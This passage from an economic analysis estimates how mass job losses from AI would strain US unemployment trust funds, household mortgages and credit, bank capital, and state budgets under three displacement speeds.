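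This estimate assumes that layoffs are spread evenly over time and across states. If large employers announced cuts in the same few weeks, or if one state lost far more jobs than the rest, local offices could receive several times their usual volume of claims. Emergency legislation could also cause confusion. Much of the confusion in 2020 came from new programmes with unclear rules, and Congress would probably be under pressure to create more.

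The repairs since 2020 are incomplete. In 2021 Congress gave the Labor Department $2 billion to fight fraud and to pay people faster and more fairly. It halved that funding in 2023, and in 2025 the Trump administration took back money that had already reached the states. Some states' claims websites still close for part of the day. Improper payments, which include both fraud and honest errors, have exceeded 10 percent of benefits in 17 of the past 20 years.

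Administrative costs rise and fall with the number of claims, so offices shrink in good times. The Labor Department put these costs at $5.3 billion in fiscal 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, and it projects $4.2 billion in 2027. States would face a sudden wave of layoffs with offices staffed for the fewest claims in half a century. They could hire more claims examiners, but training them takes months.

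### How much the funds hold

Each state keeps its unemployment taxes in its own trust fund at the U.S. Treasury. Federal law sets no minimum balance. At the start of 2026 the funds held a combined $75.3 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026).

A dollar total reveals little about whether a state has saved enough, so the department compares each fund with what past recessions cost that state:

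**solvency score = (reserves ÷ yearly wages) ÷ (average of benefits ÷ yearly wages in the three costliest recent years)**

"Recent" means the last 20 years, or longer if needed to include three recessions. A fund that scores 1 could pay a year of benefits at a typical recession level with no tax income. Arkansas held reserves equal to 1.55 percent of wages, and benefits in its three costliest years averaged 1.46 percent, so it scored 1.06 and just met the standard. Colorado held 0.55 percent against an average of 1.36 percent and scored 0.40.

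Only 18 of the 53 funds scored at least 1 at the start of 2026, down from 31 at the start of 2020. Texas scored 0.04, New York 0.06 and California zero. Oregon had the highest score, 2.46.

A fund with a passing score can still run out. Georgia, Hawaii, Louisiana, Nevada, New Mexico and Virginia all met the standard going into 2020 and had to borrow. Regular state benefits cost $125 billion in fiscal year 2020, up from $27 billion the year before. The score is based on past recessions, so it doesn't measure whether a fund could withstand a shock larger than any of them.

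### Federal loans and the tax that repays them

When a state's fund is empty, federal law still requires the state to pay benefits, and the state can borrow the money from a federal loan account. That account can borrow from the Treasury's general fund, which it owed $15 billion at the end of fiscal 2025. A state fund can therefore run out of money without any claimant missing a payment.

After the 2008 recession, 36 of the 53 programmes borrowed. California's debt peaked at $11.0 billion, and Michigan, New York and Pennsylvania each owed nearly $4 billion at their peaks. Eight states also sold bonds to pay off federal loans, sometimes at lower interest. Federal loans did not fall close to zero until about 2018.

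Fewer programmes borrowed after 2020, but the total was larger, with loans to 23 of them peaking at $54.7 billion in April 2021. Many states then refilled their funds with federal pandemic relief money, and they couldn't count on similar aid in a wave of AI displacement. By January 2026 only two borrowers remained, owing $21.4 billion, nearly all of it California's. The Congressional Research Service put California's debt at $18.7 billion at the end of June, when it was the only borrower left.

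Employers eventually repay these loans through the federal tax. If a state owes money on January 1 two years in a row and doesn't repay it by November 10 of the second year, its employers lose 0.3 points of their 5.4-point credit against that tax. They lose another 0.3 points each year until the state repays.

| California employers | Federal tax rate | Cost per worker |
|---|---|---|
| No unpaid loan | 0.6 percent | $42 |
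| 2024 | 1.5 percent | $105 |
| 2025 | 1.8 percent | $126 |
| 2026, basic penalty only | 2.1 percent | $147 |
| 2026, with the largest possible extra charge | 5.9 percent | $413 |

The extra charge applies to states that have owed money for at least five years and whose own taxes are low compared with the benefits they pay. California's extra charge was zero in 2025.

Even the larger penalty would matter little to a firm deciding whether to keep an accountant. But it is the same for everyone who earns at least $7,000, so it adds proportionally more to the cost of employing part-time and low-paid staff, whose jobs are the kind displaced workers may end up taking. It also raises less money if a state has fewer workers. The Labor Department expects states to still owe $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2031, assuming unemployment of 3.7 percent.

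California accrued $628 million in interest on its unemployment insurance loans in fiscal 2025. A state may spend its unemployment tax only on benefits, so it has to pay the interest from its general budget or a separate charge on employers. Only the 18 states that met the solvency standard could borrow without interest in 2026, provided they repaid by September 30, so the states most likely to need loans would pay the most for them.

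Borrowing affects claimants a few years later. Until the 2000s, nearly every state offered 26 weeks of benefits. Several cut their limits after the 2008 recession, when their funds were empty and they had to choose between raising taxes and lowering benefits. North Carolina cut both the amount and the duration in 2013, and Equitable Growth reports that the state's workers then took lower-paid jobs that matched them less well.

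### The sum at each speed

The cost of displacement to the state funds is roughly:

**extra benefits = jobs lost × share who claim × weeks paid × weekly benefit**

Just under a third of unemployed people collect benefits and just under half are eligible, so about two-thirds of those who are eligible claim. A reasonable guess is that the same share of displaced workers would claim, since nearly all of them would qualify at first. Because the jobs don't return, this estimate assumes that claimants would collect for 26 weeks, at the current average of $492 a week.

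For the fast case, that gives 16 million × 2/3 × 26 × $492, or about $136 billion. The funds normally take in about $3.7 billion a month in taxes and pay out $3.4 billion. By the seventh month of the fast case, they would pay out nearly $15 billion a month. Losing a tenth of all jobs would also reduce the funds' tax revenue, but only by about $4.5 billion a year.

| Case | People claiming | Extra benefits | When $75.3 billion would run out if states shared it | New federal loans needed |
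|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 200,000 a year | $2.6 billion a year | Never | Few or none |
| Recession-speed | 6.7 million over two years | $85 billion | After about two years | About $35 billion |
| Fast | 10.7 million in a year | $136 billion | In the tenth month | About $74 billion |

In the slow case, the $6.2 billion surplus that the Labor Department projects for fiscal 2026 would cover the extra benefits more than twice over. Many of the jobs would also disappear through attrition, and people who quit usually can't claim benefits.

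States don't share their reserves, so they would need loans long before the national total ran out. The loan estimates, and the dates in the next table, assume that every state loses the same share of its jobs and pays extra benefits in proportion to its total wages.

| State | Reserves as a share of yearly wages | Fund empty, recession-speed case | Fund empty, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0 percent | Already borrowing | Already borrowing |
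| Texas | 0.04 percent | Month 4 | Month 2 |
| New York | 0.10 percent | Month 6 | Month 3 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.51 percent | Month 17 | Month 7 |
| Ohio | 0.65 percent | Month 21 | Month 9 |
| Oregon | 6.39 percent | Never | Never |

In the fast case, about 20 of the 53 programmes would avoid borrowing, but they account for only about 13 percent of the country's wages. Most of the largest states would borrow before the end of the year. The new loans would be about a third larger than the total at the 2021 peak, on top of what California already owes.

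The recession-speed estimate is probably too low. When hiring slows, people who would have lost their jobs anyway also take longer to find new ones. If ordinary claims lasted 22 weeks instead of 16, benefits would cost nearly $16 billion more a year, and the national reserves would run out after about 18 months instead of two years. The formula puts about 3.5 million people on benefits at once in this case, including those claiming today, compared with about 6.6 million on regular state benefits at the worst point of 2009. Displaced professionals would also collect more than the average $492 in states with high caps. However, some people would find work in less than 26 weeks, and states with short limits on benefits would pay much less.

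The weekly payments should continue in all three cases. The federal government can lend $74 billion, which is much less than the $850 billion that unemployed people received during the pandemic. But each person's payments would stop when their weeks of benefits ran out. In the fast case, people who lost their jobs in January would start to run out of benefits in July, while employers were still laying others off.

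### When extra weeks start automatically

A permanent federal programme, Extended Benefits, adds weeks of benefits when a state's unemployment is high. The federal government and the state each pay half. No state has paid these benefits for any week of unemployment since April 2022.

Every state must start the extra weeks when its insured unemployment rate over a 13-week period is at least 5 percent and at least 1.2 times the average for the same weeks of the previous two years. The insured rate is the number of people claiming regular benefits divided by the number of jobs the programme covers. States may add easier tests. One starts the extra weeks at an insured rate of 6 percent, regardless of the rate in earlier years. Another starts them when the ordinary unemployment rate is at least 6.5 percent and at least 1.1 times what it was in either of the two previous years.

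The extension lasts 13 weeks or half the state's normal limit, whichever is shorter, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*. A state that normally pays for 12 weeks adds six. States that use the ordinary unemployment rate to trigger the extension can offer up to 20 extra weeks once that rate passes 8 percent.

None of the tests includes economic growth, so displacement could trigger the extra weeks of benefits even if output was rising. But the 5 percent threshold would be hard to reach. The insured rate was 1.2 percent in August 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026). Based on the department's May figure of 153.5 million covered jobs, a national rate of 5 percent would require about 7.7 million claimants, about four times the current number.

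In the slow case the insured unemployment rate would hardly change. In the fast case it would reach about 4.7 percent, just below the 5 percent threshold for extended benefits, even though total unemployment might be 13 percent. States with heavier losses would pass the threshold. Short limits on weeks of benefits make it much harder for a state to qualify, because people who have used up their weeks no longer count toward the rate. In a state that pays for only 12 weeks, the rate in the fast case would reach about 2.8 percent.

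The ordinary unemployment rate is a better measure here because it would reach 10 percent or more in both faster cases if displaced workers kept looking for jobs. But most states have not permanently adopted a test based on it. During the pandemic, when the federal government paid the whole cost of the extra weeks of benefits, 13 states adopted such a test and arranged for it to lapse when full funding ended.

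The comparison with earlier years also causes a problem if the jobs never return. Suppose unemployment in a state rises steadily from 4 to 10 percent over two years and stays there. Twenty months after it stops rising, the rate is less than 1.1 times what it was in either of the previous two years. The extra weeks then end for everyone at once, including people partway through them, although unemployment is still 10 percent. Congress faced this problem after the Great Recession, and in December 2010 it temporarily let states look back three years instead of two.

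Otherwise, any extra weeks of benefits would require a new law. Congress has created temporary benefits nine times since 1958, each time in response to a recession and never when employment was falling but the economy was growing strongly.

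## Mortgages, credit cards and other household borrowing

When unemployment benefits don't cover the bills, people use their savings or borrow. American households already owed $19.1 trillion in September 2026, including $13.4 trillion in mortgages (Derby, 2026, *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*). Credit card debt had reached a record $1.29 trillion (Bragg, 2026, *Credit card debt hits record high as Americans struggle with cost-of-living*). A layoff can end access to new loans the same day, because lenders ask for proof of income. It affects existing loans more slowly, since most people keep paying until their money runs out.

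Few signs of that were visible in late 2026. About 5 percent of household debt was behind on payments, close to the pre-pandemic share. Mortgages were in better shape than cards or student loans. The share of card balances at least 90 days late rose from 7.6 percent in 2022 to 12.8 percent in early 2026, according to *How Distressed Are Consumers?* (2026), published on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. New card delinquencies rose sharply between 2022 and 2024, as Derby reports, but have since levelled off. The more recent increase in late balances therefore probably reflects old unpaid debts that remain on credit reports.

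### Getting a new loan

Federal rules require a mortgage lender to check that a borrower can repay, which for most people means checking a job. Lenders also limit how much of a borrower's income can go on debt:

**debt-to-income ratio = monthly debt payments ÷ monthly income before tax**

The payroll manager on $96,000 a year earned $8,000 a month. If the manager pays $2,200 on a mortgage, including property tax and insurance, $500 on a car loan and $100 on a credit card, these payments equal 35 percent of income. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that guarantee about half of American mortgages, accept up to 50 percent, so the manager could probably have borrowed more in August. On unemployment benefits of $500 a week, the same payments would equal 129 percent of income. Most lenders would not count the benefits as income, because they end within months.

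Lenders usually confirm a borrower's job again in the last ten working days before a sale closes. A buyer laid off during that time can lose the house and sometimes the deposit.

The same checks stop unemployed owners from refinancing to lower their payments. The Federal Reserve usually cuts interest rates when unemployment rises, which lets people with jobs refinance their mortgages more cheaply. Anthony DeFusco and John Mondragon's *No Job, No Money, No Refi* (2020) studied a rule change at the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages for people with small down payments. When the change shut unemployed borrowers out of a simplified refinancing programme, refinancing fell sharply among those who were probably out of work.

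A credit card issuer has to consider a customer's ability to pay before it opens an account or raises a limit, but it need not review the limit after a layoff, which it often doesn't know about. In *Can the Unemployed Borrow?* (2024), J. Carter Braxton, Kyle Herkenhoff and Gordon Phillips linked credit reports to earnings records and found that people who lost their jobs kept much of their access to credit. Those with room under their limits borrowed more, while those already close to their limits tended to default.

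That access depends on issuers not cutting credit limits. Between 2008 and 2010 they closed accounts and cut limits, and the total credit available on American cards fell by about a quarter. An issuer that expected many of its customers to lose their jobs to AI would have a reason to cut limits before anyone missed a payment.

### From layoff to missed payment

Suppose the payroll manager, whose job ended on September 18, 2026, has $18,000 in savings and collects $500 a week in unemployment benefits for 26 weeks. The manager goes without health insurance and cuts living costs to $1,500 a month. When the benefits end in March, the manager starts putting living costs on the credit card and keeps the remaining cash to pay debts.

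| Period | Cash at start | Benefits | Debt payments | Living costs paid in cash | Cash at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–March | $18,000 | $13,000 | $16,800 | $9,000 | $5,200 |
| April | $5,200 | None | $2,800 | None | $2,400 |
| May | $2,400 | None | $2,300 (misses the car loan) | None | $100 |
| June | $100 | None | $100 (misses the car loan and the mortgage) | None | $0 |

The manager first misses a mortgage payment on June 1, 2027, more than eight months after the layoff. On August 1 the manager misses a third, the point at which researchers usually count a mortgage as in default. Federal rules generally bar a mortgage company from starting foreclosure until a loan is more than 120 days overdue, which would be at the end of September, a year after the layoff. Car lenders can often repossess much sooner, and someone without a car has fewer jobs to choose from.

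Buying COBRA coverage at $833 a month would have used another $5,000 by the end of March, and the manager would have missed the mortgage payment on April 1. The example leaves out severance pay, tax on the benefits and early withdrawals from a 401(k).

### Why people stop paying

Economists have three main explanations for mortgage default. Owners may choose to stop paying because they are "underwater", meaning they owe more than the home is worth. They may stop because an event such as a layoff has left them unable to pay. Or default may require both, since an owner who loses a job but isn't underwater can sell the home.

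Ganong and Noel tested these explanations in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (2023), using 3.2 million borrowers whose mortgage records they could link to bank accounts at JPMorgan Chase. Bank deposits are an imperfect measure of hardship, so they needed a comparison group. They used owners with equity, meaning those whose homes were worth more than their loans. These owners have no reason to walk away from their homes, so only a setback such as lost income can explain their defaults. Ganong and Noel measured how far these owners' incomes fell before default, then did the same for underwater owners.

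Incomes fell almost equally among defaulters who were underwater and those who were not. If many underwater owners had been walking away by choice, their incomes would have fallen much less. Ganong and Noel estimate that a setback alone caused 70 percent of underwater defaults, a setback combined with negative equity caused 24 percent, and negative equity alone caused at most 6 percent. By their estimates, preventing the setbacks would have prevented 94 percent of these defaults, compared with only 30 percent for preventing negative equity.

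Other economists put the share of defaults by choice much higher. In *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?*, Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2018) used a national household survey from 2009 to 2013 and found that losing a job raised the likelihood of default as much as a 35 percent fall in equity did. But they also found that 38 percent of defaulting households could have paid without cutting their spending. Ganong and Noel think such estimates are too high because surveys miss some of the setbacks households face. They reanalysed survey data with a comparison group like their own and again found little default by choice.

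The disagreement is mostly about owners who still have enough income to pay. Both studies find that losing a job matters a great deal, so layoffs would cause defaults even if house prices never fell. The setbacks in Ganong and Noel's data also include illness and divorce, so layoffs account for only part of their 94 percent.

Home equity is hard for an unemployed owner to use. If the manager owes $270,000 on a house worth $400,000, the $130,000 of equity would cover more than two years of bills. But few banks will lend against it to someone without an income, and selling a house can take months. Ganong and Noel point to such obstacles to explain why owners with equity miss mortgage payments.

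### The payment pauses of 2020

Unemployment rose higher in 2020 than after 2008, but far fewer loans went bad.

| | After 2008 | 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10.0 percent | 14.8 percent |
| Share of household debt behind on payments | Rose to about 12 percent | Fell from just under 5 percent to 2.7 percent |
| House prices | Fell by more than a quarter from their 2006 peak | Rose |
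| Payment relief | Mostly negotiated loan by loan | Available on request for most mortgages, automatic for most federal student loans |

In March 2020 Congress let anyone with a federally backed mortgage, about 70 percent of all mortgages, stop paying for up to 180 days and then ask for 180 more. Regulators later allowed some borrowers 18 months. Borrowers only had to state that the pandemic had caused them hardship. By June, about 4.3 million homeowners had paused their payments, roughly one in twelve of those with mortgages. They still owed the money, but most could add it to the end of the loan. Federal student loan payments stopped automatically, with no interest, until autumn 2023. Many banks offered shorter pauses on credit cards and car loans.

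Part of the fall in delinquency came from how it was defined. Mortgage companies had to keep reporting a paused loan as up to date if it was up to date before the pause. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, counted paused loans as delinquent, so its figures for loans 90 days late jumped in 2020 (McBride 2026, *MBA*).

The relief still helped, because most people got their jobs back before they had to start paying again, and the extra $600 a week in unemployment benefits covered other bills until then. A pause would help much less if the jobs were gone for good. If the payroll manager could stop paying the mortgage for 12 months from October 2026, the first missed payment would move back only six months, from June to December 2027, because savings would still go on food, the car and other bills. The manager would also owe another $26,400.

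Mortgage relief has also become less generous since then. McBride reports that Marina Walsh of the Mortgage Bankers Association thinks the removal of pandemic-era relief terms over the past year may be adding to borrowers' difficulties.

### Student loans without an income

Federal student loans are the main exception to the rule that borrowers need a job, because the government lends to most undergraduates without checking their credit or earnings. It also bases many borrowers' payments on income, so those payments should fall after a layoff, but many people have still fallen behind. At the end of September 2026, 10.9 percent of student debt was at least 90 days late or in default, up from 9.4 percent a year earlier (Farrington 2026, *New York Fed*). The rate at which balances newly became 90 days late fell from 14.26 to 7.72 percent over the year, so the main problem is that people already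 behind have not caught up.

The budget law of July 2025 gives anyone who has taken out a new federal student loan since July 1, 2026 a choice between fixed payments and the Repayment Assistance Plan. The plan charges between 1 and 10 percent of income, with a minimum of $10 a month even for borrowers with no income. A graduate earning $60,000 a year pays $250 a month. The plan normally bases payments on the last tax return, so a borrower who has just lost a job generally has to send proof of the lower income or keep paying the old amount.

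Unemployed student loan borrowers have been able to postpone payments for up to three years, but the law abolishes this for loans made from July 2027 and limits most other postponements on them to nine months in any two years. A borrower who has done the paperwork may owe only ten dollars a month, but one who hasn't will be in default after about nine months without paying. The government can then take tax refunds and part of any future wages.

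### Whether the safest mortgages would stay safe

Lenders consider a mortgage "prime" if the borrower has a good credit record and a steady income. Several widely read essays in February 2026 argued that AI would soon threaten such borrowers. One, by the AI executive Matt Shumer, drew 85 million views, according to Fortune (2026). *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by the finance newsletter CitriniResearch (2026), covers mortgages most fully. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2 percent. CitriniResearch calls it a scenario, not a prediction.

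Many of the borrowers who caused trouble in 2008 could never have afforded their loans. The borrowers in Citrini's essay have credit scores of 780 and put 20 percent down, and their lenders checked their incomes properly. But a credit score measures past repayment, and repaying a 30-year loan depends on future income. One character in the essay loses a $180,000 job as a product manager and earns $45,000 as an Uber driver. If her mortgage cost $4,200 a month, 28 percent of her old pay, it would now exceed her entire monthly income of $3,750. In the essay, savings hide the distress for two or three quarters. Then house prices fall in cities such as San Francisco, because the likely buyers have lost income too.

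Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, according to Lichtenberg (2026). The essay's dates already look wrong, because its first wave of AI layoffs begins in early 2026 and layoffs were still rare that November. The mortgage argument could still hold if the layoffs came later.

Ganong and Noel's evidence supports Citrini on defaults. People stop paying when their income falls, and a high credit score doesn't make up for lost income. It is less clear that lenders would lose much money, because that depends on what the house would sell for. About one in four borrowers owed more than their house was worth during the Great Recession, compared with roughly 2 percent in 2025.

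In *Q3 Update* (2026), the housing analyst Bill McBride gives two reasons to expect no surge in foreclosures: lenders have been careful, and most owners have substantial equity. His *Q3 NY Fed Report* (2026) shows that most new mortgages now go to people with credit scores above 760. Mass displacement would undermine the first reason, because lenders check incomes that borrowers may later lose. The second would hold up much better. An owner with equity who can't pay can sell, clear the debt and rent somewhere cheaper, which is miserable for the family but costs the lender almost nothing.

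How well this works depends on the size of the loan and the fall in prices. The table shows what an owner would have left after selling a house that was worth $400,000 before prices fell, assuming selling costs of 6 percent.

| Loan outstanding | Prices unchanged | Prices down 11 percent, Citrini's figure for San Francisco | Prices down 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $270,000 (the payroll manager) | $106,000 | $65,000 | $7,000 short |
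| $320,000 (a recent buyer, 20 percent down) | $56,000 | $15,000 | $57,000 short |
| $386,000 (a recent FHA buyer, 3.5 percent down) | $10,000 short | $51,000 short | $123,000 short |

In Citrini's scenario, prime borrowers could sell their homes and repay their mortgages, though some would have little to spare. They could not do so after a 30 percent fall in home prices. Recent FHA buyers could not do so even if prices held. According to McBride, 11.74 percent of FHA loans were already at least one payment late in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 2.73 percent of conventional loans. Defaults would therefore probably rise first among borrowers with small down payments, such as clerks who bought recently, and reach well-paid professionals later.

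Professionals also have more savings, as Manning and Aguirre's index suggests, but if they can't find comparable jobs, those savings will only delay default.

Lenders don't publish debt figures by occupation, so the share owed by exposed workers is a guess. Managers, professionals and office staff hold a little over half of American jobs, and the first two groups earn well above the average, so the three groups together probably owe more than half of all mortgage debt. If all 16 million layoffs in the fast case fell on these workers, nearly one in five would lose their jobs. Many would live in the same few cities, which would make it harder for them to sell their homes.

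### Who would bear the losses

Banks would bear only a small part of the losses on mortgages. If a borrower defaults on a loan that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac has guaranteed, the company repays the investors. The government took control of both companies in 2008 and put about $190 billion into them. It also insures or guarantees FHA and veterans' loans, which make up roughly another fifth of the market. Private insurers cover part of the loss on many other loans with small down payments. Taxpayers could therefore bear much of the cost of a wave of defaults.

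The Federal Reserve tests each year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. In its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), unemployment rises from 4.5 percent in late 2025 to 10 percent in the third quarter of 2027, nearly the same path as the recession-speed case. House prices fall by 30 percent and share prices by 58 percent. Its *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* projects losses of $708 billion at 32 banks over nine quarters.

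| Type of loan | Projected loss | Share of the loans lost |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | $203 billion | 17.1 percent |
| Loans to businesses | $158 billion | 9.0 percent |
| Commercial property | $77 billion | 8.8 percent |
| Car, student and other consumer loans | $54 billion | 7.3 percent |
| First mortgages | $22.5 billion | 1.5 percent |

A loss of $22.5 billion at a rate of 1.5 percent implies that these banks hold about $1.5 trillion of first mortgages, a ninth of the national total. At the same rate, the whole market would lose about $200 billion. The actual loss would probably be higher, because the FHA's borrowers are riskier than the banks'. The banks in the test hold most of the country's card debt, however, and they have no house to sell when a cardholder stops paying.

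The banks would survive, earning $719 billion before loan losses, roughly enough to break even. Their main capital ratio, which compares shareholders' money with assets weighted by risk, would fall from 12.8 to 11.2 percent and then recover. The ratio was 5.2 percent in early 2009, according to the Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables*, and the legal minimum is 4.5 percent. Synchrony, which specialises in store cards, would lose a fifth of its loans and still make $8.8 billion before tax because card interest rates are high. First Citizens would come closest to trouble, with a ratio of 6.7 percent.

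The fast case is more severe than the test, since unemployment could reach 13 percent and the jobs would not return. If losses on mortgages, cards and other consumer loans were twice as large as in the test, banks would lose another $285 billion, or about 2.3 percent of their risk-weighted assets, and their combined capital ratio would fall to a low near 9 percent. Some banks would need new capital. But if AI kept profits and share prices high, banks would lose less on business loans than the test assumes. The test leaves out smaller banks, credit unions and nonbank lenders.

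Mortgage companies that aren't banks look more fragile. They collect the payments on more than half of American mortgages, and when a borrower stops paying, they often have to advance the money to investors and wait to get it back. A company that manages 100,000 loans of $250,000 each for a fee of 0.25 percent a year earns about $5.2 million a month. If 5,000 borrowers who each owe $2,000 a month stop paying, it may have to advance $10 million a month, nearly twice its fees. These companies have no deposits and depend on bank credit. In April 2020, regulators limited the advances to four months of payments on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and Ginnie Mae, which guarantees securities backed by FHA loans, offered emergency funding.

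### Defaults at each speed

A rough estimate of defaults could assume that half of displaced workers live in a home with a mortgage and that one in five of their households falls three payments behind. Most unemployed homeowners kept paying even in the Great Recession, often with a partner's wages or help from relatives.

| Case | Extra mortgages three payments behind | Share of about 52 million mortgaged homes |
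|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30,000 a year | 0.06 percent a year |
| Recession-speed | 1.0 million | 1.9 percent |
| Fast | 1.6 million | 3.1 percent |

In September 2026, 2.1 percent of mortgages were at least 90 days late or in foreclosure. The fast case would raise that to about 5 percent, compared with nearly 10 percent at the worst of the Great Recession. The assumption of one in five may be too low if the jobs never return. At two in five, the share would reach about 8 percent in the fast case.

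In the slow case, lenders would hardly be affected, and the main effect would be on how much people could borrow. If debt payments were limited to 45 percent of gross income, the accountant who moved from an $80,000 job to a $60,000 one could carry payments of $2,250 a month instead of $3,000.

Loan figures would be a late warning in the faster cases. In the fast case, people without savings would miss card and car payments within weeks, but mortgage records would look close to normal for much of the year. A worker with the payroll manager's savings and benefits who lost a job in the last month of that year would not miss a third mortgage payment until the following autumn.

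## State and local budgets

A state starts losing income tax on the first payday after a layoff, which can be months before the worker's family misses a mortgage payment. Employers deduct the tax from wages and usually send it to the state within days. Sales tax revenue falls next, as the household spends less. Property tax revenue, which pays for much of local government, depends on home and office values and can take years to fall.

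The federal government loses revenue in the same way but can borrow to cover the gap, which states mostly can't do. Every state except Vermont has some legal requirement to balance its operating budget, and as Dynan and colleagues note, state and local rules roughly limit borrowing to what governments spend on capital investment. Some states only require the governor to propose a balanced budget, while others forbid carrying a deficit into the next year.

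California's constitution requires a budget plan that leaves the state's main operating account above zero at the end of the coming year, but one-time money can satisfy that rule. According to *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026), from the nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature, the governor's May 2026 plan relied on about $20 billion of reserve withdrawals and skipped deposits, plus $4 billion of borrowing, even though tax revenue was booming.

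### Revenue and reserves

States pay for schools, universities, prisons and their share of Medicaid largely from a general fund of their own taxes. *Fiscal Survey of States* (White, 2026), a report for the National Association of State Budget Officers, gives the revenue mix that governors expected for fiscal 2027, which began in July 2026 in most states.

| Source | Share of general fund revenue | Likely effect of a layoff |
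|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 44.3 percent | Falls at the next payday |
| Sales tax | 29.6 percent | Falls as the household cuts back |
| Corporate income tax | 9.2 percent | May rise if the employer's profits do |
| Everything else | 16.8 percent | Little change |

These are national totals. Some states, including Florida and Texas, don't tax wages at all.

States' rainy day funds, the reserves they keep for downturns, are large by historical standards. They held $191 billion at the end of fiscal 2025, more than twice the 2019 total, but spending has grown faster than savings. *States face more budget pressures amid rising costs, slow growth* (Kiowa County Press) reports that the median state could run for 47.8 days on its reserves in 2025, down from a record 54.5 days a year earlier. Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) found that 16 states planned withdrawals in their fiscal 2027 budgets,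 an unusually high number outside a downturn.

### How soon cuts follow

If large employers announced layoffs in January 2027, state income tax withholding would fall in February, or later if severance pay delayed the drop. State officials would see the decline in their monthly reports, but they usually wait for April's tax returns before revising the revenue forecast. The legislature would then have to balance the budget that starts on July 1, so the layoffs would affect school and agency budgets about six months after they began.

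Layoffs that begin in August, just after the budget takes effect, may force the governor to cut spending partway through the year. States can do that quickly. In fiscal 2020, which ended in most states about three months after the pandemic layoffs started, 19 states cut their budgets mid-year because revenue fell short. By White's count, none had done so the year before.

### Medicaid costs rise as revenue falls

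Medicaid accounts for 20 percent of state general fund spending, second only to schools at 34 percent, and its enrollment rises when people lose their jobs. Between late 2007 and mid-2010, Medicaid gained more than seven million enrollees while employers cut 8.7 million jobs.

The federal government pays at least half of the cost for most enrollees, under a formula that compares incomes:

**federal share = 1 − 0.45 × (state income per person ÷ national income per person)²**

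For a state with incomes at 90 percent of the national average, the federal share is 1 − 0.45 × 0.9², or about 64 percent. The formula gives states little help in a sudden downturn. It uses a three-year average of old data, so a fall in incomes in 2027 would first affect the federal share in October 2029. It also measures only relative income, so if AI lowered incomes by the same percentage in every state, no state would get a larger share.

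The federal government pays a fixed 90 percent of Medicaid costs for adults who qualify through the Affordable Care Act's expansion. If such an adult's care costs $8,000 a year, the state pays $800. If a displaced worker's child joins ordinary Medicaid and needs $4,000 of care a year, the state can pay $2,000, because the federal share there can be as low as 50 percent. The new work rule for expansion adults would save states little because it would limit enrollment in the group that costs them less per person.

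### Costs that the 2025 law moves to states

The budget law of July 2025 reduces federal support for Medicaid and for SNAP, the food assistance programme formerly called food stamps. These are the main dates in the law as Congress passed it.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | States pay 75 percent of SNAP's administrative costs instead of 50 percent |
| October 2027 | States with SNAP error rates of 6 percent or more start paying 5 to 15 percent of benefits |
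| October 2027 | The limit on taxes that states use to help fund Medicaid starts to fall in states that expanded it |
| January 2028 | Extra Medicaid payments to hospitals through private insurers start to shrink |
| October 2031 | The Medicaid tax limit reaches 3.5 percent of providers' revenue, down from 6 percent |

Nearly every state raises part of its Medicaid money by taxing hospitals and other providers. A state might collect $100 million from hospitals, draw $100 million in federal matching money, and pay the hospitals $200 million for treating Medicaid patients. If the tax limit reduces what the state can collect, the state also loses the federal money that would have matched it.

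The federal government has always paid for SNAP benefits in full, so when need surged, states paid only some extra administrative costs. Enrolment rose from about 28 million in 2008 to nearly 48 million in 2013 without straining state budgets much. From October 2027, many states will for the first time pay part of every additional benefit, although the law lets states with the highest payment error rates start up to two years later.

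Hurried work could also raise a state's SNAP costs. A state pays 5 percent of benefits if its error rate is between 6 and 8 percent, 10 percent if the rate is between 8 and 10, and 15 percent above that. A state that issues $2 billion of benefits a year would pay $100 million at an error rate of 7.9 percent and $200 million at 8.1 percent. From fiscal 2029, the state's share depends on its error rate from three years earlier, so mistakes that overworked staff made during a wave of layoffs would cost the state money when its reserves might be gone.

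California's Legislative Analyst estimated that the law would add $1.3 billion to the state's costs, according to CalChamber Alert's *Legislative Analyst Details State's Fiscal Outlook, Budget Problem* (2025).

### The long squeeze after 2008 and the surprise after 2020

State tax collections fell by about 10 percent between fiscal 2008 and fiscal 2010. In April to June 2009 they were about 17 percent lower than a year earlier, mostly because income tax revenue fell sharply. From fiscal 2009 to 2012, states had to close gaps totaling more than $500 billion between expected revenue and the cost of existing services. State and local governments cut roughly 700,000 jobs between 2008 and 2013, and were still cutting three years after private employers had started to hire again.

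Extra federal money for Medicaid eased the pressure on state budgets. Congress raised the federal share by 6.2 percentage points in every state from October 2008, and by more where unemployment had risen sharply. In the hardest-hit states that normally paid half, the state's share fell to about 38 percent. The aid totaled roughly $100 billion. The economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared states that received different amounts and estimated that each additional $100,000 supported 3.8 jobs for a year, mostly outside government, health and education. But the aid ended in June 2011, when national unemployment was still about 9 percent.

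In 2020 state officials prepared for another budget crisis, but it did not come. California expected a large deficit but had a record surplus of $97.5 billion in 2022, followed by an estimated deficit of $56 billion over the next two fiscal years, according to CalMatters (2025). Nationally, states collected $416 billion more than they had planned to spend between fiscal 2020 and 2023. White attributes the surplus to rapid job growth, strong consumer demand, inflation, federal stimulus and share prices.

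AI displacement would probably reduce income tax revenue more than the pandemic layoffs did, because office workers pay more income tax than service workers and their jobs would not return. Share prices might well rise again, as they did during the pandemic.

### Local services after the factories closed

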